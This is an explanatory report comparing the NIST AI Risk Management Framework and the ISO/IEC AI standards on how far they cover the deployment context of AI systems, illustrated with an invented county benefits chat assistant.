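# Risk management frameworks for AI systems and whether they cover deployment context

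## What an AI risk framework is and what deployment context means

An AI risk management framework is a published set of outcomes and actions that help organisations find, measure and reduce the risks of AI systems. The best known comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency for measurement and technical standards. Congress called for the framework in a 2020 law, and NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023 after three workshops and two public drafts. It is meant for organisations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also publish standards on AI risk management.

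An AI system can pass every test in its developer's laboratory and still do damage in a hospital or a welfare office, because of who uses it there, for what purpose and under which rules. Those conditions make up the deployment context. People who work with AI risk frameworks disagree about how much the frameworks cover. Whether they cover deployment context is hard to settle, partly because "cover" has several meanings.

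NIST is also revising the American framework. The White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to the web page for NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Since September 2026 the US administration has used "Super Intelligence", or SI, as its name for all AI. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), now has that title, though it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under the old name.

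### Risk and risk management

NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The consequences can be good or bad, an idea NIST adapted from ISO 31000, a general risk management standard for all kinds of organisations. For bad consequences, NIST draws on a White House budget office circular and describes risk as a function of how much harm an event would do and how likely it is. NIST does not specify the function, so an organisation may multiply two numbers, place a system on a coloured grid, or reach a judgement through discussion. NIST also does not set a risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its aims. Two organisations could therefore follow the framework, assess the same system, and reach opposite decisions about whether to deploy it.

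NIST defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to ...", a definition it takes word for word from ISO 31000. A manager following this definition controls the organisation, and affects the AI system through changes to staffing, purchasing and procedures. Engineers often talk about risk as a property of a model, and some of the disagreement over deployment context comes from this difference.

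### Frameworks, standards and laws

NIST's framework is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. ISO 31000 is a standard, but it contains only guidance. ISO (2018) states that organisations cannot use it for certification, although auditors may draw on it. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, applies the same guidance to AI. NIST has matched that standard against its own framework and notes that the standard follows the structure of ISO 31000, with extra recommendations where AI needs them. IEC (2023) lists organisations that develop, deploy or use AI among the standard's intended readers.

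ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, requires an organisation to establish, implement, maintain and keep improving an "AI management system" (IEC, 2023). This system is the set of policies, roles and procedures through which the organisation runs its AI work. An auditor can check such requirements, so BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from the British standards body, describes the standard as certifiable.

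Unlike a standard, a law is compulsory, and it may also cover different things. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says that the standard is mainly about an organisation's practices and processes, while the European Union's AI Act is about how organisations develop and deploy individual systems, with an emphasis on product safety. A company certified under the standard could therefore still face a legal question about one of its products.

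"Framework" has other uses too. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI in lending, payments and fraud detection, and banks would be unwise to ignore it (OCC, 2026). The companies that train the most capable models write frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will handle severe risks from their own models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these policies against 65 criteria, notes that they go by many names, including "preparedness framework" and "responsible scaling policy".

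Risk management frameworks use different labels for similar steps. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds four components in the leading standards: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, mitigating them, and governing the process. The criteria for the companies' policies fall under nearly the same four headings, and NIST's functions (govern, map, measure, manage) are similar. The dispute is mainly about whether to apply these steps to a model, a product, or an office where people work with a product, and few people in it object to the steps themselves.

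### A model, a system and its use

In a hypothetical example, a county benefits office wants to shorten its telephone queue, so it buys a chat assistant from a software vendor and puts it on the website where people apply for food and housing support. The vendor pays a large AI company for access to the assistant's underlying language model instead of training one itself. The model is general-purpose, meaning it can be used for many tasks that its developer did not choose in advance.

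The model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. The AI system is the working product, which consists of the model, the vendor's instructions to it, the county's eligibility documents, the chat window, and the filters that block some answers. The system is in use when, for example, a seasonal farm worker opens the chat window on a phone at night and asks whether last summer's wages count as income.

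Each of these can fail while the others are in order. The model may be excellent while the county's eligibility document is out of date. Or the document may be current and the answer correct, but the worker may read a cautious, general reply as a refusal. The out-of-date document is a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm but has not yet done so. Harm occurs when the worker believes an answer based on that document and never applies, so the family goes without support the law allows it. The county then has no refusal on file and no appeal to review, so the problem may not appear in its usual statistics.

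The AI company is the model's developer, and the vendor is the system's developer. The county is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own services. The users are the applicants, along with any caseworkers who take over a conversation from the assistant. The affected people are a larger group that includes the worker's children and perhaps a neighbour who hears about the answer and decides not to apply either. NIST makes the same distinction, noting that affected people do not necessarily interact with the system.

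### Who acts at each stage

NIST divides a system's life into stages and describes the work done in each. The right-hand column below applies this scheme to the invented county.

| Stage | Work that NIST places there | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Design | State the system's purpose, assumptions and context; gather and clean data | The vendor and the county decide what the assistant is for; the county supplies its rules and forms |
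| Development | Build or select a model, train it, test it | The AI company trains the model; the vendor selects and adjusts it |
| Deployment | Run a pilot, check fit with older systems and with the law, manage change among staff, evaluate users' experience | The vendor connects the assistant to the county's website; the county tries it out and prepares its caseworkers |
| Operation and use | Run the system, assess its output and impacts regularly, track incidents, offer redress | The county watches the service and handles complaints; applicants ask their questions |

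Testing takes place in all four stages, and NIST advises organisations to separate the people who build and use a model from those who verify it. For the design stage alone, NIST names data scientists, product managers, funders, lawyers, members of affected communities, and experts in diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The last group is an obvious candidate for deletion in the revision.

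The order of the stages suits a system that one organisation builds for one purpose. NIST says risk management should ideally begin with planning and design in the setting where people will use the system. That is only partly possible with a general-purpose model. The AI company finished training, the most expensive part of development, before anyone at the county had thought of a chat assistant, and the county had no say in the training.

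When an organization buys an AI system, "deployment" can mean either the developer's release of the product to the market or the buyer's introduction of it. The Center for Inclusive Change, commenting on NIST's second draft, proposed a revised diagram in *AI Actors Across the AI Lifecycle* that made these separate steps and added procurement, adverse incidents and grievances. NIST's final framework describes deployment as a single group of tasks and lists procurement separately. The distinction applies to the county, which introduced the assistant months after the vendor began selling it, to people the vendor had never met.

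Developers and deployers also know different things about a system. NIST observes that organisations developing a system often lack information about how others may use it, and that deployers may not realise that their own use carries risks the developer did not foresee. Its remedy is for everyone involved to share responsibility, but how to share it remains unsettled. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reported on a workshop about AI incidents with more than 400 participants, listed clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among tasks for future work.

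### Context, and what makes it sociotechnical

NIST's most exact definition of context is in a later report (NIST, 2025) on the pilot of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). This programme tests AI applications with fixed prompts, with people who try to make them fail, and with ordinary users. The definition, taken from the usability standard ISO 9241-11, is a combination of users, their goals and tasks, their resources, and the technical, physical, social, cultural or organisational environment in which they use a product. Context can also include the ways in which the product and other systems depend on one another.

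For the county, that means applicants whose English and patience vary; their goal of getting support, which differs slightly from the county's goal of a shorter queue; a small screen, with no caseworker awake to answer questions; and eligibility rules that change every year. The definition is too narrow for present purposes because a usability standard starts from the person using the screen, which leaves out the farm worker's neighbour. Deployment context has to include affected people as well as users, along with the rules that govern the decision.

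"Sociotechnical" is the usual word for this mixture of technology, people and institutions. One of the applications in the ARIA pilot planned meals, and its testers asked for recipes that fitted their diets. Suppose it suggests a dish with nuts. The dish is harmless to most people but may be dangerous to someone with an allergy, depending on whether that person mentioned the allergy, whether the application took account of it, and whether the cook reads the ingredients before starting. NIST's staff therefore asked testers to rate the information and to say how likely they were to prepare the meal. The application's score also depended on how it was tested, and indicated more risk under fixed prompts than with ordinary users.

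NIST and its critics agree that AI systems are inherently socio-technical. NIST's 2023 framework describes risks that can emerge from how people use a system, who operates it, and the social setting. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a model's accuracy, goes further. It argues that if the origins, effects and remedies of harm are all socio-technical, purely technical expertise cannot replace expertise in people and institutions. A county that accepted this argument would want someone who knows how applicants behave to help choose the assistant and have the power to reject it.

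### Four things that "cover" can mean

In the least demanding sense, a framework covers deployment context if its writers tell organisations to consider users, affected people and surroundings. A reader can check this by reading the document. NIST's framework meets this test easily. NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023) summarises the framework's map function as recognising context and identifying the risks that come with it.

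In a more demanding sense, a document covers deployment context if it makes someone responsible for that context as well as naming it. For example, it might require the county to find out whether applicants misread the assistant's answers, and the vendor to give the county what it needs to do that. Shared responsibility meets this standard poorly because the AI company, the vendor and the county can each assume that one of the others is checking.

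"Cover" can also mean that organisations do what a framework says about deployment context. The framework's wording is poor evidence of that; surveys, audits and published assessments are better. NIST warned in 2023 that using its AI Risk Management Framework would not by itself give organisations the accountability, culture and incentives that effective risk management needs.

The most demanding sense is that the work reduces harm. The county might write a thorough impact assessment, train its caseworkers and read the chat logs every week, and still find that as many eligible people give up as before. To know whether harm fell, someone would have to measure what happens to applicants, preferably comparing them with applicants at a similar office without the assistant.

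Three positions recur in the debate. Defenders of the frameworks say they already cover how AI systems are used, because NIST and the standards bodies ask organisations to consider context from planning through daily operation. Critics say the frameworks miss the social and organisational sources of harm, because each organisation decides for itself how closely to look for risks and how to respond to them. Others argue that developers can best address the most serious risks in the model before release, because safeguards built into the model carry over to every later use.

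People who hold these positions are often answering different questions. Defenders mostly cite the text, and sometimes the responsibilities it assigns. *Unsafe at any AUC* grants that NIST tries to define risk management as a holistic activity of the organisation, but objects that NIST chose flexibility over prescription. Quoting the text does not answer that objection, which is about responsibility and practice. Those who would manage risk in the model are making a claim about reducing harm, particularly one class of harm. A model that refuses to help build a weapon will also refuse on the county's website, whatever the county does, but refusing does not correct an eligibility document that is a year out of date.

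## The case that NIST's framework covers use: what it asks at each stage

Defenders of NIST's framework can point out that, once an organisation has basic governance in place, NIST expects it to start with the Map function, which establishes the context in which people will use a system. NIST warns that risk management is difficult without this knowledge, and it bases later testing and response on what the organisation learns in Map. On this view, testers should find out who will act on a system's answers before they test the model, because otherwise they can't tell which errors matter.

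Many organisations had already adopted AI principles when NIST launched the framework in January 2023. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, said at the launch that it would help them "convert those principles into practice", according to Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). A principle such as fairness gives the staff of a county benefits office little to do, but they have a task if their manager asks them to write down who will use the chat assistant and what happens to those people when it is wrong. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government worked on the framework over 18 months, according to the overview page of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

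### The four functions

Govern covers an organisation's policies, training, lines of responsibility and dealings with suppliers. Under Map, the organisation describes a system's purpose, its setting and its likely effects on people. Under Measure, it tests the system and tracks the risks it identified under Map, using quantitative or qualitative methods. Under Manage, it decides what to do about those risks, assigns staff and money to them, and responds when something goes wrong.

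Each function has numbered categories, which are divided into subcategories, so MAP 1.1 is the first subcategory in the first category of Map. A practitioner's guide on Mondaq, a legal and professional advice site, gives totals of 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Measure has the most subcategories, with 22, and Manage has the fewest, with 13. NIST words nearly all the subcategories as outcomes and lets the organisation decide how to achieve them.

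In the AI RMF Playbook, an online companion to the framework, NIST suggests actions for achieving the framework's outcomes. Like the framework, the Playbook is voluntary. Users can choose the suggestions that suit them, assemble their own guidance and submit material for others to use. NIST planned to update the Playbook frequently, incorporating comments twice a year, and expects to formally review the framework by 2028.

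Govern applies to all of an organisation's work on AI risk, while the other functions can apply to one system at one stage of its life. The county would therefore set up Govern once and keep it current, then go through Map, Measure and Manage for each AI system it buys.

### The subcategories on use, arranged by stage

NIST groups the subcategories by function and does not assign each one to a stage. The table takes those that bear most directly on use and arranges them by when an organisation would first need them. Several could fit in more than one row.

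| Stage | Subcategory | What should be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Design | MAP 1.1 | A record of intended purposes, relevant laws and norms, and the "prospective settings in which the AI system will be deployed" |
| Design | MAP 1.6 | Requirements gathered from the people concerned, and design decisions that "take socio-technical implications into account" |
| Design | MAP 3.3 | A "targeted application scope" that fits the system's capability and context |
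| Design | MAP 5.1, 5.2 | The "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact", and staff who regularly seek feedback on impacts |
| Development | MAP 2.2 | A description of the system's "knowledge limits" and of how people may use and oversee its output |
| Development | MEASURE 2.5 | Evidence that the system is valid and reliable, with the limits of that evidence |
| Deployment | MAP 3.4, 3.5 | Processes for "operator and practitioner proficiency" and for human oversight |
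| Deployment | MEASURE 2.3 | Performance results "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" |
| Deployment | MANAGE 1.1 | A decision on whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to proceed |
| Operation and use | MEASURE 2.4 | Monitoring of the system's "functionality and behavior" in production |
| Operation and use | MEASURE 3.3 | Ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes |
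| Operation and use | MANAGE 4.1 | A monitoring plan that includes user input, appeal and override, incident response and decommissioning |
| All stages | GOVERN 5.1, 5.2 | Ways to collect feedback from outside the team and to build it into the system |
| All stages | GOVERN 6.1, 6.2 | Policies on risks from suppliers, and a fallback if a high-risk supplier's system fails |

MAP 1.1 is the broadest of these. The considerations NIST lists under it include the types of users and their expectations, the possible effects on individuals, communities and society, and the assumptions behind the system's purpose. Unlike the usability definition NIST later used in its ARIA pilot, MAP 1.1 covers the law and people who never use the system, so a county that followed it would have a reason to consider the farm worker's neighbour.

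Some of the other wording is looser than it first appears. MEASURE 2.3 requires test conditions similar to those of deployment, but the organisation judges how similar is enough. A vendor might think typed questions from its own staff are close to questions from applicants, and the county might disagree. MEASURE 2.4 concerns the behaviour of the system and its components, so an engineer could satisfy it by tracking response times and error messages. What happened to an applicant after the chat ended falls under MEASURE 3.1, which mentions performance "in deployed contexts", and MEASURE 4.3, which mentions "field data about context-relevant risks". An organisation that adopted 2.4 but skipped the other two would monitor the product without learning much about its use.

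### The benefits office goes through the functions

Suppose the county decides to follow the framework closely before it puts the assistant on its website. Every figure in what follows is invented.

The county starts with Govern. The head of the benefits department signs a policy accepting responsibility for decisions about the assistant, which is executive leadership's role under GOVERN 2.3. The department adds the assistant to its list of AI systems (GOVERN 1.6) and writes down who will test it, who will read complaints and who can turn it off (GOVERN 2.1). For GOVERN 5, it arranges a monthly call with a food bank and a legal aid clinic, whose staff hear from people who have given up on the county. One employee sorts the complaints from that call and sends the valid ones to the vendor. For GOVERN 6, the contract requires the vendor to give notice before changing the underlying language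 model, and the department plans to put a callback form on the website if the AI company's service fails.

Map produces the longest file. Under MAP 1.1, the staff record that most evening visitors use phones, that a quarter of them write in Spanish, and that the income limits change every October. A caseworker mentions that applicants often mistake a cautious answer for a refusal, so the county adds a requirement under MAP 1.6 that the assistant must never tell anyone they are ineligible. NIST's own example of a requirement is similar in form ("the system shall respect the privacy of its users"). The sheet on knowledge limits (MAP 2.2) states that the assistant cannot see anyone's case file and has no information newer than the eligibility document the county supplies. The scope statement (MAP 3.3) allows questions about programmes and paperwork. Caseworkers must pass a short exercise in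 spotting wrong answers before they take over conversations (MAP 3.4). Because no caseworker is available at midnight, the oversight procedure (MAP 3.5) is for the assistant to offer a callback the next working day.

For MAP 5.1, the staff estimate how likely each effect is and how serious it would be. NIST suggests drawing on expected use, past uses in similar settings, public incident reports and outside feedback. The county expects 3,000 conversations a month, about 200 of them on seasonal earnings. A neighbouring county's assistant gave misleading answers to 6 per cent of such questions, which would mean 12 a month here. Caseworkers guess that half the people who received them would give up, so about six households a month would lose support they are entitled to. Each would lose $250 a month for six months, or $1,500, so the expected loss from one month of conversations would be $9,000.

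The telephone queue also does harm, because about 90 seasonal workers a month hang up before they reach anyone. NIST says that a system meant to assist or replace human work needs some baseline for comparison, and admits that such baselines are hard to work out. The county knows how many callers hang up but not how many call back, so it records the figure in the file and notes what it doesn't know.

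The file then goes to the department head for what NIST calls an initial go/no-go decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. The county has already set its own tolerance under MAP 1.5, which is that the assistant may deter no more than two eligible households a month. The estimate of six exceeds that limit. The department head could reject the assistant, or hire two temporary telephone staff, which NIST would count among the "viable non-AI alternative systems" that an organisation should consider under MANAGE 2.1. Instead, the department head narrows the scope and approves the project on the condition that the assistant sends every question about seasonal earnings to the callback list. A one-page decision memo records the estimate, the limit and the reason for the change.

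At the Measure stage, the county starts with the most significant risks, as MEASURE 1.1 advises, and has to document any it will not or cannot measure. One that it lists is the risk that a neighbour hears about a bad answer and never applies. The vendor has already run 100 scripted questions containing the word "seasonal", and the assistant sent all of them to the callback list. The county then invites 40 applicants with seasonal work to try the assistant on their own phones in the office lobby. They ask about picking cherries or a job last summer, and the assistant answers nine of them directly when it should have offered a callback.

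Nine misses in 40 is a rate of 22.5 per cent. At that rate, 200 questions a month would produce 45 direct answers, of which 6 per cent, or 2.7, would be misleading. If half the people misled gave up, the county would lose between one and two households a month, just inside its limit. But NIST calls for results to include measures of uncertainty, and 40 people is a small sample. The true miss rate could plausibly be between about 12 and 38 per cent, and at the upper end the county would lose about 2.3 households a month. The county sends the result back to the vendor, which teaches the assistant more ways of describing seasonal work. In a second trial with 40 other applicants, the assistant misses two. The test report includes both trials and warns that every applicant in them had managed to get to the office.

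At the start of Manage (MANAGE 1.1), the county uses its test results to determine whether the assistant achieves its purpose and to decide a second time whether deployment should proceed. The county describes the remaining risk in a notice to applicants beside the chat window (MANAGE 1.4) and gives the duty supervisor authority to switch the assistant off (MANAGE 2.4). Under the monitoring plan (MANAGE 4.1), a caseworker reads a sample of conversations every week and checks the eligibility document whenever the rules change.

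In October the caseworker is on leave, so the new income limits reach the document nine days late. Staff find the error during the weekly reading, and the logs show 31 conversations about income in those nine days. The county corrects the document, calls the 22 people who left a number, and asks the food bank to help reach the others. MANAGE 4.3 covers this kind of notice to affected communities. Staff record what happened in the incident log and reopen the Map file to add a second person to the October check.

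Every failure in this story, including the outdated document and the cautious reply that reads like a refusal, has a subcategory in the framework that could have led the county to look for it. This is the best evidence for the defenders' claim that the framework's text covers use. The claim is weaker if "cover" means making someone responsible, because the county supplied the names and deadlines itself.

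### What NIST admits about measurement

NIST acknowledges the limits of testing before release. It says that risks measured in a laboratory or controlled environment may differ from those that emerge in real settings. It adds that an organisation may get different results by measuring early and late in a system's life, because some risks are latent at first and grow as the system changes.

Developers and deployers may also disagree about the same system because they know different things about it or use different metrics, and NIST warns that a developer may not be open about the metrics it used. For example, the vendor and the county both tested whether the assistant passed on questions about seasonal work. The vendor used 100 scripted questions and the county used 40 applicants, so only the county's test included the words applicants use. If the vendor had reported a perfect score without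 the questions behind it, the county could not have seen why the results differed.

NIST adds in its introduction to Map that the people in charge of one part of a system's life often can't fully see or control the other parts, and that later decisions and conditions can undermine good intentions at an earlier stage. People can also oversimplify or game metrics, and a metric may miss differences between groups. In an appendix on how people work with AI, NIST observes that quantifying complex human behaviour can remove context that an organisation needs to understand the effects on people.

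Critics of the framework make several of the same points. Defenders can answer that NIST made them first and suggested remedies for most of them: testing under conditions like those of use, continued monitoring, and involving people from outside the team. MEASURE 1.3, for example, calls for independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. But each of these remedies is optional, which weakens this defence.

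### What NIST leaves to each organisation

The county in the example was unusually diligent, and NIST's framework also permits a much less thorough effort. NIST says that some organisations "may choose to select from among the categories and subcategories", while others may have the capacity to apply them all. Once governance is in place, an organisation may carry out the functions in any order that it thinks adds value. NIST also states that the actions are not a checklist.

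NIST chose this approach deliberately. It lists "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" among the attributes that guided the drafting, along with being voluntary, resource-efficient and independent of any particular legal regime. One argument for the approach is that the same document has to serve contexts as different as a hospital, a bank and a two-person software firm, and a fixed list of tests would suit some of them badly. NIST recognises that small and medium-sized organisations may face different challenges from large ones. A county with two IT staff might abandon a compulsory list of 72 items but manage the 15 that matter most to its applicants.

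A drawback of this flexibility is that an organisation can set a high risk tolerance and still follow the framework. In the example, the outcome depended on the county's limit of two households a month. Had the county chosen ten, the first estimate of six would have passed, and the assistant would have gone live answering questions about seasonal earnings. The county would still have met MAP 1.5, under which an organisation determines and documents its tolerance. It could also have met MEASURE 2.6, which requires that the remaining risk not exceed that tolerance. Under MEASURE 1.3, an organisation also consults users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so one with a high tolerance may consult fewer of the people who could tell it that the tolerance is too high.

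Organisations' freedom to set their own risk tolerance has limits. NIST tells them to follow existing laws and sector rules on risk tolerance, and to define a reasonable tolerance where none exist. It also says that development and deployment should stop when severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage the risk. But NIST does not check whether organisations do this. It also concedes that where people cannot decide what tolerance to set, a risk management framework may not yet be easy to apply.

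The wording also leaves open who is responsible, because most subcategories don't name a person or organisation to do the work. MAP 3.5, for example, requires that processes for human oversight "are defined, assessed, and documented", but doesn't specify by whom. GOVERN 2.3 is one of the exceptions, since it names executive leadership. The omission matters little inside a single organisation, where a manager can assign the work, but the county's assistant involves three organisations. An appendix to the framework helps somewhat by describing the tasks of designers, developers, deployers and operators. It makes those who deploy a system responsible for "contextual decisions relating to how the AI system is used". The county could quote that line to its own staff, but it would need the contract to require anything of the vendor.

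NIST has listed much of this as unfinished work. Its top priorities, set out in a Roadmap published alongside the framework, include methods for developing reasonable risk tolerances, guidance on how people and AI systems should work together, and ways of testing systems "from a socio-technical lens". NIST also plans case studies of organisations that have used the framework, and a way to measure the framework's effectiveness. How much of this work NIST does itself will depend partly on its resources.

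### The revision ordered in 2025

NIST is rewriting the text cited by those who argue that its framework covers use, to carry out a July 2025 White House order on misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the plan in an online archive of AI policy documents, lists the instruction under "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values". The government's reasons are that developers should build AI systems with freedom of expression in mind, that government policy should not interfere with that aim, and that the AI the government buys should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". The plan does not give a separate reason for each of the three topics.

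DEI seems to have mattered most to the administration, at least in the related change to federal purchasing. FedScoop reported that a senior official called it the "main" target of the effort to control which AI developers federal agencies may contract with. The official may have had different priorities for the framework.

The administration did not order NIST to withdraw the framework. Elsewhere in the plan, it complains that sectors such as healthcare are slow to adopt AI, partly because of "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards." It also calls for testbeds where researchers can pilot AI systems in secure, real-world settings. It would have had little reason to ask for these if it wanted less attention to conditions of use in general.

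The effect of the deletions depends on which lines they remove. The words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in the running text of the 2023 framework. (The generative AI profile of July 2024 is a separate document.) The closest item to climate change is MEASURE 2.12, which covers the environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing models, and it is unclear whether NIST will treat that as a reference to climate change. Diversity does appear, in two subcategories. Under MAP 1.2, the people who establish context should "reflect demographic diversity and broad domain and user experience expertise". Under GOVERN 3.1, a diverse team should inform decisions throughout a system's life, and the examples of diversity given are demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds.

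NIST could delete the word "demographic" from both and still ask for a team with mixed expertise. This would keep much of the value, since the caseworker's knowledge of how applicants read cautious answers came from professional experience. But it would remove the explicit prompt to ask whether anyone on the team resembles the people affected. A county team with plenty of expertise but no one who had done seasonal work might not have thought of the cherry pickers until the lobby trial. NIST would also have to rewrite the category heading of GOVERN 3, which is entirely about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, or move GOVERN 3.2, the item under it on defining people's roles in overseeing AI systems.

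Arnold & Porter's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's advice to companies, warns that deployers who rely on the framework may have to supplement it to keep protecting against the risks linked to the deleted terms. Because the framework is voluntary, they can write the old wording into their own policies. However, many organisations will probably adopt the current version as it stands, so fewer people will be prompted to consider those risks.

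NIST says it is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework*, but it has announced no new wording and appears to have released no public draft as of early December 2026. The framework's main page, whose latest news item dates from April 2026, still offers version 1.0 for download. The notice of the revision appears on that page and above the tables of subcategories in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023).

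NIST has moved faster on other work. Its programme page, updated on 30 September 2026, says it is accepting comments until 6 October on a draft called the TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). In its November report on incident management, NIST proposes to update its guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents and to explore new resources to help model developers prepare for AI incidents. It also lists monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents as further work. All of this is relevant to MANAGE 4 and to how the county would have learned of a fault that began with the AI company.

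### A profile for critical infrastructure

NIST usually responds to the criticism that the framework is too general by pointing to profiles, which are versions fitted to one sector, technology or use. An organisation can also write two profiles of its own, one describing how it manages AI risk now and the other how it wants to, and then work on the gaps between them. NIST prescribes no template for either kind.

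The newest profile is for critical infrastructure, which includes energy, water and transportation, according to the ANSI notice *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note of 7 April by Sheh and Stanley (2026), says NIST intends the profile first to guide operators towards specific risk management practices, and then to help them communicate their requirements to developers and other suppliers in a form those suppliers can act on. The second step would address a weakness of the general framework, in which the deployer knows the setting but the developer controls the model. A water company, for example, could tell a vendor what its treatment plant needs before the vendor builds anything.

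The note's examples involve physical conditions. In one, the operators of a plant monitoring system watch for environmental changes that take it outside the range of conditions in which it has been verified. In another, a system that optimises operations "degrade[s] gracefully" in bad conditions and alerts human supervisors. Sheh and Stanley also want the profile to account for old equipment, widely scattered sites and limited resources, none of which would show up in a test of the model alone. They also ask for deterministic behaviour, where the same input always leads to the same result, which is hard to achieve in systems built on generative models.

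Defenders see the profile as an example of the framework working as NIST intended, with sectors adding their own detail to a general text. But by developing the profile, NIST also admits that operators of power grids and waterworks need more than the general text. The concept note announces the work but doesn't provide the guidance. In it, NIST asks operators which existing policies need reinterpreting and where they find the present advice confusing or contradictory. To gather answers, NIST has set up a community of interest open to all sectors and their suppliers, according to its *Concept Note* page.

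*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 3 December 2026) argues that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of American infrastructure, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. A water company that installs an AI monitoring system this winter can work from NIST's 2023 framework, but it will have to decide for itself which of the 72 subcategories apply to a pumping station.

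## What the ISO/IEC standards require and what a certificate shows

An organisation that follows NIST's framework can leave out the parts it doesn't want, and no outsider checks the rest. Certification to an international standard seems to deal with both problems, because an auditor checks the organisation against fixed requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects individuals and society.

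Only ISO/IEC 42001 can lead to a certificate. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes 42005 as a method for internal use, without formal certification. 42001 therefore uses "shall" where 42005 uses "should". An auditor can fault a county under 42001 for having no risk criteria, but nothing in 42005 is mandatory.

ISO and IEC expect organisations to combine the standards. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), treats 23894 as the standard for risk and 42001 as the standard for conformity assessment. It adds that both highlight the need to consider effects on individuals and societies. An organisation applying 42001 would use 23894 for advice on how much risk to accept. AI has its own risk guidance because it raises problems that ordinary software doesn't. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best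 practices of Responsible AI* (2025) traces these problems to AI's ability to learn from data, make decisions by itself and interact with the real world.

### Context and risk assessment in 42001

Clause 4 of 42001 is about the context of the organisation, whereas context in NIST's Map function means the setting in which people will use a system. Clause 4.1 requires an organisation to determine the external and internal issues that affect whether its management system achieves its intended results (ISO/IEC, 2023). The organisation must also consider the intended purpose of its AI systems, determine its own role in relation to them, and decide whether climate change is relevant, which is one of the topics the White House told NIST to remove. A note gives examples of relevant issues, including law, competitors, contracts, and the culture and values surrounding the use of AI.

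Suppose the county benefits office from the earlier hypothetical example applies 42001 to its chat assistant. Under clause 4.1, the staff would record that the county deploys the assistant but did not build it, and that the income limits change every October. Clause 4.2 concerns "interested parties", which include anyone a decision can affect and anyone who believes it affects them. The farm worker and the neighbour both qualify. But the county decides which interested parties are relevant, what they require, and which of those requirements its management system will address. It could record that applicants need reliable answers at night and then leave that need out of the management system.

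Under clause 4.3, the organisation sets the boundary of its management system. If the organisation is part of a larger body, the requirements apply only to the part inside that boundary. A county could include its IT department but leave out the benefits office, whose staff hear from applicants. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore read its scope first.

Clause 6.1.1 brings the standard closer to use. The organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and it must determine risks according to the system's domain, application context and intended use. The county's limit of two deterred households a month would be one such criterion. Clause 6.1.2 then requires a process for risk assessment, in which the organisation:

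- identifies risks that help or hinder its AI objectives;
- assesses the potential consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies;
- assesses how likely those consequences realistically are, where this applies;
- determines the level of each risk, compares it with the criteria and decides which risks to treat first.

The process must also be able to produce consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. If the county estimated six households a month with one method, it would find it hard to get under its limit by switching to another. NIST's framework is less firm on this point. Both documents let the organisation set the limit itself.

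### Risk treatment and the statement of applicability

After assessing its risks, the organisation chooses how to respond to them and works out which controls it needs to do so. Clause 6.1.3 calls this step risk treatment. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a weekly reading of conversations. The organisation then compares its controls with a reference list in Annex A to check that it has not missed any it needs. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains. Under NIST's framework, by contrast, most outcomes have no named owner.

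*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts 38 controls in Annex A, under nine objectives. The headings in the final draft of 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023) roughly indicate how many concern use. Nine controls deal with a system's life cycle, including one on deployment (A.6.2.5) and one on operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6). Three deal with use: processes for responsible use (A.9.2), objectives for responsible use (A.9.3) and the system's intended use (A.9.4). Another three cover relationships with other organisations: the allocation of responsibilities (A.10.2), suppliers (A.10.3) and customers (A.10.4). Four concern impact assessment, with separate controls for effects on individuals and groups (A.5.4) and on society (A.5.5).

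The county would most naturally put its weekly reading of conversations under A.6.2.6, and the rule that the assistant answers only questions about programmes and paperwork under A.9.4. A.10.2, on allocating responsibilities, addresses a problem that NIST left largely open. The county could use it to record who tells whom when the underlying language model changes, and use A.10.3 to check that the vendor meets its responsibilities.

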